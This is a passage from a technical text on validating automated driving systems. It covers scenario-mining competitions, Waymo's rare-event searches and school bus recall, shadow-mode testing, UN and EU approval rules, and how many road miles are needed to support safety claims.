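Scores fell because the test became harder. According to the organisers' page for *RefAV*, the 2026 edition has 600 annotated visual events, up from 120, and every description is now true of some recordings and false of others. The best entry's lead over the baseline grew from 3 points to 12, which suggests that the methods improved. *SMc2f* (2026) cites a method called SM-Agent as the 2025 winner. *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (Deng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that a baseline of that name scored 23.3 in the 2026 results, below RefProg.

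The carmaker Xiaomi's entry came third with 36.4. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, measured what each part of it contributed on the validation recordings:

| Version | HOTA-Temporal |
|---|---|
| Language model writes the program once | 22.1 |
| Also repairs broken tracks | 24.0 |
| Also uses sturdier functions and a model that looks at the images | 31.5 |
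| Also runs the program and corrects it | 34.0 |
| Also rewords the description | 35.0 |

The largest gain came from the functions. A vision-language model now answers questions that can't be answered from positions and speeds, such as those about traffic lights, road surfaces and what a pedestrian is doing. The last step needs care, because "passing" and "overtaking" can require different programs.

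Deng and colleagues added a final check, in which a vision-language model examines the scene and discards the match if it doesn't detect the event. Their entry scored 27.9. Such a check reduces false alarms, but it can't add matches, and it may discard a rare event that the model fails to recognise.

AutoMine had the best result for finding the right moments, with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 77.2%, where guessing gives 50%. As with criticality filters, false alarms dominate when events are rare. If sensitivity and specificity are both 77% and the event occupies one moment in 1,000, the search flags about 300 false moments for every true one and misses nearly a quarter of the true ones. An engineer can use such a search to collect examples, but not to count how often something happens or to conclude that it never did.

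The test recordings total only about 4.2 hours, and Davidson and colleagues consider RefProg too slow for real-world use. A second competition, NVIDIA's *AV Causal Scenario Retrieval Challenge* (2026), includes descriptions of causes, such as one car braking because of another. NVIDIA plans to release the final results on 29 November 2026.

### How Waymo selected rare events

Waymo has published the most detailed account of a search at fleet scale. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a data set of 4,021 segments for testing end-to-end models. They sorted driving logs into 11 categories, including construction, cyclists, cut-ins and road debris, and wrote search criteria for them, such as a cyclist losing control nearby, a route change caused by a road closure, or an animal on the road. For the "spotlight" category, they used Google's Gemini model to help find scenes with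 unusual objects.

In a case study, Xu and colleagues started with 6,391,012 miles of recent driving. The automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers accepted 30% of those, leaving about 2,070 miles, or roughly one mile in 3,100. Waymo's 0.03% figure for how rare the scenes are comes from this result.

The figure measures how much driving passed both filters. Reviewers looked only at what the automatic search kept, so nobody knows how many difficult scenes it discarded. The criteria also rely on automatic labels for objects, tracks and predicted movements, so, like criticality metrics, they can miss a scene when the software misses an object.

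Xu and colleagues also show one way to turn a scenario found in the logs into a repeatable test. Raters choose the moment when the car must make a decision. A separate model proposes up to 64 paths, software narrows these to a small, varied set, and the raters pick three and score each from 0 to 10. They deduct two points for a violation of safety, law or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency.

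A planner that stays close to one of these paths gets that path's score. At speeds of 11 m/s or more, it counts as close if it is within one metre sideways and four metres lengthwise after three seconds, with wider limits after five. The score falls quickly beyond these limits, to a minimum of 4. If the best path nearby has a score of 8 and the planner is 1.2 metres to the side of it after three seconds, the score for that moment is 8 × 0.1^0.2 ≈ 5.0.

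This method works for a flock of birds, for which no one could calculate a time to collision. But it is open-loop, and the motion shortcut may help planners, because they receive the car's past speed and the raters choose a moment when the recorded car has already begun to react.

### Mining from the model's side

The searches described so far look for unusual traffic. A developer can also look for places where the driving model has trouble, whatever the traffic looks like.

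The oldest signal is a disengagement, in which a human driver takes over. Engineers can search for disengagements without first defining the problem, but they depend on the driver paying attention. If the car runs a red light on an empty street while the driver is looking elsewhere, there is no disengagement. Drivers also take over for convenience. After any takeover, the recording no longer shows what the model would have done, so engineers have to continue the scene in a simulator.

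Silent running, which Tesla calls shadow mode, works without a takeover. A candidate model receives the live camera images and plans a path while a person or an older model drives. The software compares the plan with what the car actually does. If the driver brakes at 2.5 m/s² because another vehicle cuts in, and the candidate plans to continue at constant speed, the planned and actual positions after three seconds differ by ½ × 2.5 × 3² ≈ 11 metres. A trigger set at five metres would save the scene.

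This gives a developer evidence about a new model from ordinary roads without letting it drive, and it can reveal sensitivity to things nobody has thought of, such as a photograph on a car. Several kinds of error still escape it:

- Silent running is open-loop, so if the candidate would have braked a second late, the next images still show the gap that the real driver preserved.
- The motion shortcut can hide a mistake, because a candidate that receives the car's speed may plan to brake as soon as the driver does.
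- If the driver and the candidate make the same mistake, nothing triggers. This is more likely in a robotaxi fleet, where the driver is usually an earlier version of the same software.

Many disagreements are harmless too, so developers need a way to sort them. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CorrectAD*, group a model's failures by cause. They worked with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, and their system proceeds in steps:

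1. It runs the planner on recorded scenes and counts a failure when the planned path comes too close to a vehicle, pedestrian or barrier.
2. For a sample of failures, experts write down the cause. A language model extracts keywords from these notes, an algorithm clusters them, and the language model names each cluster.
3. For every other failure, a vision-language model looks at the images with the planner's output drawn on them, picks one or more of the named causes and describes what went wrong.
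4. A language model turns this into a request for similar scenes. The system finds matching descriptions and road layouts in the training data, and a video generator produces new scenes from them.
5. The planner trains on the old and new scenes together, and the process starts again.

Ma and colleagues report that this corrected 62.5% of failures on nuScenes and 49.8% on the company's own data. On nuScenes, UniAD's collision rate fell from 0.31% to 0.19%. AIDE, an earlier method that retrieves existing recordings instead of generating new ones, reduced it to 0.28%. VAD's collision rate fell only slightly, from 0.22% to 0.20%.

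These are open-loop results on a data set where a planner without cameras can also do well. The definition of failure is also narrow, since braking for a shadow on an empty road doesn't count if there is no collision. The names for the causes start from what experts saw in a sample, and a plausible name doesn't prove that the cause is right. If the model labels glare as the cause of a crash, engineers should remove the glare from the scene and check whether the planner still crashes. Some examples of each failure also have to stay out of the training data so that engineers can test whether retraining fixed it.

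### Waymo and the stopped school bus

American law generally requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, unless a median divides the road. Waymo's difficulties with this rule are unusually well documented, including in its own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The system involved has separate prediction and decision functions and is not a pure end-to-end model.

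| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues a software release with a new method for predicting what other road users intend |
| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on while the bus's stop arm is still out |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars |
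| 10 December | Waymo files a recall for 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo found the September event through field monitoring, though it led to no crash and no citation. A search for near misses might well have discarded it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the agency's own investigation, which began on 17 October.

The cause was an interaction between two functions. Waymo's software was already designed to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. With the new prediction method, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. After the update, staying stopped takes priority.

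Waymo states in the recall report that it validated the update before deploying it, but not whether it had tested stopped school buses before the August release. We therefore cannot conclude from the report that the scenario was missing from Waymo's tests. The software's designers had considered school buses, since it treats them differently from other vehicles.

The Austin Independent School District counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo had written on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of the cars involved in those five may not have had the update yet. Waymo also tested two of its cars with seven school buses in a four-hour session with a district, whose representative said there were two or three more violations afterwards. By mid-January 2026 the Austin count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless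 Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

At least one of the later cases had a different cause. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account of an event on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Software that sorts failures by outcome would group this event with the September one, but changing the car's priorities could not have prevented it.

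Later in 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

The school buses' cameras were useful because they record every vehicle that passes. They therefore capture violations that a robotaxi does not report because it failed to recognise the bus's signals.

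### New category, new parameter or new value

When engineers find a scenario in the logs, they have to decide where it belongs in the catalogue. The school bus would need a new category in a motorway catalogue. A city catalogue that already has an entry for stopped school buses could still miss the September failure, because the car did slow down or stop, and a test that ended at that point would have recorded a pass. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes a vehicle that "failed to stop and remain stopped". To test whether the car remains stopped, the entry needs a parameter for how long the bus waits and a pass criterion that applies until the bus's lights go off.

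A find can lead to four kinds of change:

| What the find shows | Change to the catalogue |
|---|---|
| A failure at values within the existing ranges | A new concrete test |
| A value outside the ranges, such as a slower car cutting in | A wider range |
| An influence that the entry leaves out, such as how long a bus waits | A new parameter |
| Road users interacting in a way that no entry describes | A new category |

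For an end-to-end model, the description alone may not show which change is right. Engineers can rebuild the scene twice, once from the catalogue parameters with ordinary surroundings and once as a reconstruction of the original street. If the model fails in both, the existing parameters probably capture the problem. If it fails only in the reconstruction, the cause may be something the parameters leave out, which engineers can look for as described in the previous section. The software version that failed on the road should also fail in the new test. If it passes, the test does not reproduce the problem, and a pass by the repaired version is weak evidence that the repair worked.

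If an end-to-end model learned to creep past school buses, its developers might have no separate function to trace the failure to and would have to infer the cause from many variations of the scene.

### When a search may stop

A developer can stop looking for new types of traffic once the Good-Turing estimate from the section on coverage shows that they have become rare enough. That estimate does not carry over to places with other driving habits. Davidson and colleagues mention the "Pittsburgh left", a quick left turn just before the oncoming traffic starts to move. Years of recordings from a fleet in Phoenix might not show how common that turn is in Pittsburgh. Op den Camp and de Gelder note that most scenario databases cover a single region or country, and they describe European projects that let users search many databases at once.

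Comparing two separate searches can indicate how many failures remain unfound. Suppose a rule search finds 60 failures in a set of recordings, silent running finds 50, and 30 are in both lists. Silent running found half of the failures that the rule search found. If it also found half of all failures in the recordings, there are 50 / 0.5 = 100 in total. The two searches together found 80, so about 20 remain. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

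The calculation assumes that failures found by the first search are no more likely than others to be found by the second. If both searches use the same object detector, they will miss the same failures, and the estimate will be too low. Records from outside the fleet, such as bus camera footage or complaints, are a better second source.

Either estimate holds for only one version of the software. School buses, their stop arms and Waymo's rule about priority vehicles all existed before August 2025, but the failure appeared when a new release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Developers therefore have to run the mined tests on every release and repeat the search that starts from the model.

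## How scenario results enter approval and release decisions

Before a new software version drives on public roads, its developer has to decide whether it is safe enough, and in many countries an authority has to approve the vehicle. Both increasingly base their decisions on a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Scenario results are part of the evidence, along with component tests and data from the road.

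### How a safety case combines the evidence

A safety case starts with a broad claim, for example that a robotaxi is acceptably safe in central Phoenix. Engineers divide it into narrower claims until they can support each one with evidence. One might be that the robotaxi avoids every cut-in crash that a careful driver would avoid. Simulated cut-ins show this only for the gaps and speeds that testers chose. Extending the result to all cut-ins requires the five premises of a coverage argument, and different kinds of evidence support different premises.

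| Evidence | What it adds to the claim about cut-ins | Premise it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cut-ins | Passes at the chosen gaps and speeds | Behaviour between tested points, if the tests are close together |
| Component tests | The detector finds cars of every colour and shape equally well | Parameters |
| Track tests | The real car behaves as it does in the simulator | Test environment |
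| Road recordings | How often cut-ins occur, and whether the catalogue's ranges include them | Categories and exposure |

Component tests save a lot of work. If a detector finds cars of every colour equally well, testers can run each cut-in with a single car. Without such tests, the developer of an end-to-end model has to repeat the cut-ins with many different cars or find another reason to believe that appearance doesn't matter.

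The different kinds of evidence can also contradict each other. If a vehicle crashes on the road in a situation it always handled in simulation, the developer has to correct both the fault and the claim about the simulator or the parameters.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted two parallel texts on automated driving at Levels 3 to 5, which the law firm Bennett Jones compares on Mondaq. UN Regulation 185 is for places where an authority approves vehicles before sale, such as the European Union, Japan and South Korea, which recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for the parties to a separate agreement, including the United States, Canada and China, and has no legal force until a country writes it into its own rules. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that decides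 it can't adopt the text is expected to notify the forum and give the reason.

Regulation 185 is still a draft after the June vote, according to a United Nations (2026) notification of 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it should take effect at the end of January 2027.

Both texts are built around the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that they do not prescribe a single performance metric. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This account comes from *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN working papers.

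The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A revision of the draft guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lets manufacturers explain how they apply this standard. They may compare the system with a model of a reference driver, assess its behaviour another way, or combine approaches, and the guidance gives none of these preference. The choice matters because an attentive model driver is a much stricter comparison than an average that includes drunk and distracted people. The guidance is still a draft, which the forum may adopt in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

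### From the ODD to a set of scenarios

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the paragraphs of Regulation 185 that concern scenarios. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has a commercial interest in a strict reading, but the quoted text is fairly clear about what a manufacturer must do:

1. Describe how it identifies scenarios, using recorded data, expert knowledge and random generation. The scenarios must include nominal, critical and failure situations. For a motorway system, these could be steady driving behind a lorry, a close cut-in, and a radar that stops working.
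2. Explain how it selects scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable situations in the ODD. Some must require the system to start a fallback, such as a safe stop, and the manufacturer must use suitable techniques to explore the parameter ranges.
3. State the method, metrics and targets it used to establish "reasonable ODD coverage".
4. Show that simulation, track tests and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case, including conditions at and beyond the boundaries of the ODD.

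An annex adds that manufacturers can measure coverage by both the scenarios they test and the abilities the vehicle shows during those tests. This is better than counting scenarios alone, because a scenario meant to provoke an emergency stop would still count if the vehicle changed lanes instead, leaving the emergency stop untested.

None of the quoted paragraphs sets a minimum percentage. The manufacturer proposes the metric and the target, and the assessor decides whether they are reasonable. The percentage depends on how detailed the categories are, so the assessor should examine the list of categories before the result. Road tests are one of the three sources of evidence in the text Foretellix quotes, so its claim that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation seems to go too far.

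### How assessors check the evidence

Assessors can run their own confirmatory tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises guidance that the European Commission proposed in April 2026 on how to choose them. The choice depends on the driving function, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case, and the assessor may also consider the system description and the manufacturer's safety claims. Tests can take place inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, and can be virtual if they stay within what the simulator can represent.

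A few dozen tests cannot establish that a vehicle is safe. A vehicle that fails 1 in 100 scenarios would still have about a 60% chance of passing 50 randomly chosen tests. But a few dozen tests can reveal errors in a manufacturer's reported results. If one in ten of the reported passes were wrong, an assessor who repeated 29 of them, chosen at random, would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. For an end-to-end model, the assessor could keep the gap and speeds from the safety case and change the street, the lighting and the other car's colour. The Commission's proposal does not mention such tests, but nothing in the summary rules them out.

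Much of the evidence will come from simulators, so the manufacturer has to show that its simulator is credible. An amendment from June 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. Earlier UN guidelines break credibility down into five properties:

- capability, meaning what the simulator can represent and with what risks
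- accuracy, meaning how well its output matches real measurements
- correctness of its data and algorithms
- usability, including the training its operators need
- fitness for purpose, meaning whether it suits this ODD and this assessment

For an end-to-end model, fitness for purpose is the hardest to establish, because simulated images can change how the model drives. The manufacturer would have to compare how the model drives in the simulator and in the real car, and repeat at least part of the comparison after retraining.

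### What monitoring adds after approval

Manufacturers must keep collecting evidence once the vehicles are on the road. According to Bennett Jones's summary, they must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, driving outside the ODD, emergency manoeuvres and cyber-security incidents.

These reports can show how often failures happen in real traffic, which scenario tests alone cannot. They can also reveal failures in categories the manufacturer considered covered. But a robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus without causing a crash does not clearly fit any of the events in the summary, so whether such failures are reported depends largely on what the final guidance counts as critical.

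The European Commission also wants to use leading indicators, which are measurements that reveal risk before a crash. It tested several on data from an American study of everyday driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, as GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, compared with 0.832 for time to collision. A value of 0.883 means that the distance makes a randomly chosen crash look more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. This result is useful, but it comes from human drivers, and such indicators have the same blind spots as the criticality metrics discussed earlier.

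### End-to-end models under the rules

The adopted rules do not appear to treat end-to-end models differently from modular stacks. The working group's mandate for the next phase requires its proposals to be "performance based and technology neutral". An end-to-end model therefore needs the same kind of safety case, although some of the evidence is harder to produce.

The group has listed end-to-end systems as a topic for that phase. On 2 October 2026, Japan proposed first identifying the issues, then discussing whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amending the text. Its paper cites benefits, such as flexible responses to traffic and less dependence on detailed maps, and concerns about limited insight into the model's decisions, poor reproducibility, and the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident. Draft amendments are due by January 2029, so specific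 rules may be more than two years away.

In a separate group on artificial intelligence, the Netherlands proposed auditing how a company manages its data, training, validation and software changes. It says this would avoid both special AI tests for each product and new approval for each model update. That would suit companies that retrain often, but an audit would be a weak substitute for repeating the scenario tests, because a well-run process does not guarantee that a particular retrained network still handles cut-ins.

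The existing rules help by assuming that vehicles do not learn while driving, so the network on the road is the one the manufacturer tested, at least until the next update.

### The European regulation and ISO 34505

The European Union has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). According to its recitals, available on EUR-Lex, the assessment relies heavily on traffic scenarios for each use case. The regulation divides these into nominal, critical and failure scenarios, as the UN text does. Engineers identify the nominal scenarios by analysing the ODD and then working out which objects and events the vehicle must respond to there.

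The European regulation is more specific, suggesting an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is one death per 250 million miles, less than half the American rate. Technical guidance from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, has a chapter on how scenario tests fit with other safety evidence.

ISO 34505, a voluntary standard published in 2025, covers an earlier step in the process. It describes how to rate scenarios by exposure, complexity and criticality, and how to turn a scenario into a test case with a purpose, steps and an expected result. It leaves others to decide how many passes are enough.

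### Waymo's collision avoidance testing in 2022

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest public example of scenario results being used in a release decision. It describes the tests Waymo ran before starting driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix. All the researchers worked for Waymo, and the software has changed many times since, but the paper is still valuable because it covers every step from choosing scenarios to making the decision.

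The tests cover the "responder role", in which another road user does something surprising and the Waymo car has to react. They exclude conflicts that the Waymo car starts, as well as sensor failures, which Waymo examined with other methods.

Waymo's engineers combined types of road user, starting positions, manoeuvres and road features, then removed combinations that could not cause a conflict or lay outside the ODD. They checked the result against American crash databases, studies of everyday driving, dashcam footage and Waymo's own recordings. Many scenarios came from an existing service in the suburbs around Chandler, Arizona. To find what was missing, they compared traffic there with traffic in the new areas. Groups of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times more likely in San Francisco. People on scooters and skateboards passed close by at speed 17 times more often in the new areas.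 The engineers therefore added scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks away from a crowd, a scooter rider swerves out of a crosswalk, or somebody jumps from the back of a delivery truck.

Most of the sensor data came from staged encounters on a test track. Engineers could then change another road user's position or speed in simulation to make the conflict more urgent. They used fully simulated sensor data for scenes that were too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as those involving light rail.

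### An attentive driver as the pass mark

Waymo compared its system with NIEON, a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. No real driver is always this attentive. The model's response time depends on how quickly the surprising event unfolds, so it reacts faster to a sudden swerve than to a gradual drift. It then tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and Waymo counts whichever works best. This makes the model harder to beat, because a real driver has to choose one without knowing the outcome. Waymo also gave the model faster responses in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists.

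The engineers sorted the scenarios into 35 safety groups by type of conflict and road user, and into two larger groups, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. In every group, the Waymo system had to do at least as well as the model on two counts:

- the number of collisions, leaving out those in which another road user hit the Waymo car from behind or while it stood still
- the number of collisions likely to cause serious injury

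A collision between vehicles counted as likely to cause serious injury if the predicted probability of such an injury was at least 5%. The threshold was 1.5% for child pedestrians and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

Waymo judged its system's results by group, which is a compromise between the two rules discussed under ISO 34502, judging each concrete scenario separately or averaging over a whole category. Good results with cars could not make up for poor results with pedestrians. Within a group, though, the system could crash where the model driver did not and still pass, as long as it avoided enough other crashes.

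### What Waymo found

The evaluation contained more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. Kusano and colleagues report that the system met the criterion for both collisions and serious injuries. They do not give the number of crashes, so readers cannot tell how narrowly it passed or in which groups it was weakest.

In reported checks of the method, running the evaluation about ten times with the same software usually changed the collision score by no more than 1.5% of a group's scenarios. Before each launch, engineers also repeated about 70 scenarios on a track with soft dummies, and the simulator had to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests. This requirement guards against a simulator that underestimates collisions overall, but extra simulated collisions in one scenario can hide missing ones in another, so the results should also be compared scenario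 by scenario.

Engineers checked the catalogue against 419 events in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have crashed in the responder role. The catalogue did not cover 106 of them, or 25%. Of these, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in new ways. Waymo added scenarios for the missing events, but estimating how many future events the expanded catalogue would not cover would require a fresh set of events.

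The release decision also required judgement, because the scores alone were not enough to decide it. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, the new software had more collisions than the previous version, though it still met the criterion. Engineers found that the new version braked earlier and harder where the old one had passed close to the pedestrian. They considered this more cautious and made no further changes, which may have been the right decision.

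### Why the method would be weaker for an end-to-end model

Two of Waymo's shortcuts depend on evidence from outside the scenario tests. The first is to leave out most of the variation in how objects look. Kusano and colleagues estimate that including every possible appearance would make the test set hundreds to thousands of times larger. Separate tests of the perception system give them confidence that the car will respond equally well to different versions of the same object. A developer without a separately testable perception system would have to justify the omission in another way. Waymo did use the complete system to test conditions that affect the whole image, rerunning the entire evaluation in simulated light fog.

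The second shortcut is to focus on medium-difficulty scenarios, where a faster reaction changes the outcome. Kusano and colleagues argue that adding many easy scenarios would not affect the comparison, because both the system and the model driver would pass them. This assumes that the system has no strange failures in easy situations, but the possibility of such failures is one of the main doubts about end-to-end models. Waymo relied on other methods to find them, including running new software on large amounts of recorded driving. A developer of an end-to-end model should add a random sample of easy cut-ins to the scenario tests.

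Waymo published a description of its safety case in 2023 and guidelines for approving software releases in 2025. In both, scenario tests are one of several sources of evidence, and no single score decides whether a release goes ahead.

### Do scenario results predict road results?

Waymo's researchers also tested the system on real crashes. In 2021, Scanlon and others reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler between 2008 and 2017, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the responding driver. A second study in 2022 compared the software with the NIEON model in the responder role. The software prevented 75% of the crashes and reduced serious-injury risk by 93%, compared with 62.5% and 84% for NIEON.

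These simulations start with crashes that human drivers had. They cannot include crashes that only an automated vehicle would cause, so they cannot predict its total crash rate.

In 2025, Kusano and other Waymo researchers compared the company's cars with human drivers in the same areas, using 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January of that year. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. A 2024 study with co-authors from the insurer Swiss Re found 88% fewer liability claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's safety page later extended the crash comparison to 127 million miles, up to September 2025, and reported 91% fewer serious-injury crashes.

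This is strong evidence that the fleet has fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo calculated most of the figures, but companies have to report crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check the counts. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because 127 million miles is less than half of the 275 million required to support a claim about fatalities, even if no fatal crashes occur.

The similarity between the 93% reduction in simulation and the 85% or 91% on the road doesn't show that the scenario tests predicted these results. The simulations covered fatal crashes in one suburban area, while the fleet data cover many kinds of crash in several cities, with later software. The 2022 scenario tests can't be compared with the fleet data at all, because their scenarios aren't weighted by how often each one occurs. Kusano and colleagues state that they did not aim to estimate a crash rate.

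A real validation would require the developer to publish an expected crash rate for each scenario category before releasing a software version, calculated from exposure and test results, and then compare those rates with the fleet's actual crash rates. The comparison would have to include crashes that fit no category. It would also take a lot of driving. If the developer predicts one serious crash per ten million miles, it should expect ten in 100 million miles, but chance alone could easily make the count anywhere from 4 to 17. By the time the fleet had driven that far, the developer would probably have replaced the software several times.

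A quicker check is to compare how test scores and crash rates rank safety groups or releases. If the safety groups with the worst test scores also have the most crashes relative to their exposure, or if releases with better scores crash less often, the scores are useful even if the predicted rates are wrong. Waymo has the data for this comparison. The result would not automatically apply to end-to-end models, because Waymo's tests rely partly on separate evidence about perception.

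### How much driving scenario tests could save

Suppose a developer combines test results with exposure and estimates that its vehicle's death rate is a tenth of the rate for human drivers. How many miles without a death would support the claim that the vehicle's true rate is below the human rate?

The answer depends on how much the assessor trusts the estimate. Let d be the probability that at least one of the five premises behind it is false. If all five are true, the death rate is r₁, the developer's estimate. If not, a cautious assessor assumes that the rate is r₀, the human rate, since a higher one would show itself sooner on the road. After n miles without a death, the odds that the vehicle is no better than human drivers are

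d × e^(−r₀n) / ((1 − d) × e^(−r₁n)).

For 95% confidence in the claim, these odds must fall to 1 to 19, which gives

n = ln(19d / (1 − d)) / (r₀ − r₁).

This is the same cautious reasoning that Zhao and colleagues used in the first section. The results below are for r₀ = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and r₁ a tenth of that, with the premises treated as independent.

| Confidence in each premise | Confidence in all five | Miles needed without a death |
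|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | None |
| 98% | 90% | 72 million |
| 95% | 77% | 175 million |
| 90% | 59% | 263 million |
| 80% | 33% | 373 million |

Without scenario evidence, the standard calculation requires 275 million miles of driving. With it, the requirement depends heavily on how sure the assessor is of each premise. An assessor who is 99% sure would need no road evidence at all (first row). One who is 98% sure would need about a quarter of the 275 million miles, and one who is 90% sure would need almost all of them.

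For an end-to-end model, the assessor is likely to doubt mainly two of the premises: that the parameters include everything relevant, and that the vehicle behaves similarly between tested points. If the assessor is 80% sure of each of these and 98% sure of each of the other three, the vehicle needs 258 million miles. Evidence about how the model responds to unmodelled variables could greatly reduce this figure, but better exposure data or a larger catalogue would hardly change it.

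A single death adds ln(10) / (r₀ − r₁), or about 235 million miles, to the distance required, because a death is ten times as likely under the human rate as under the developer's estimate.
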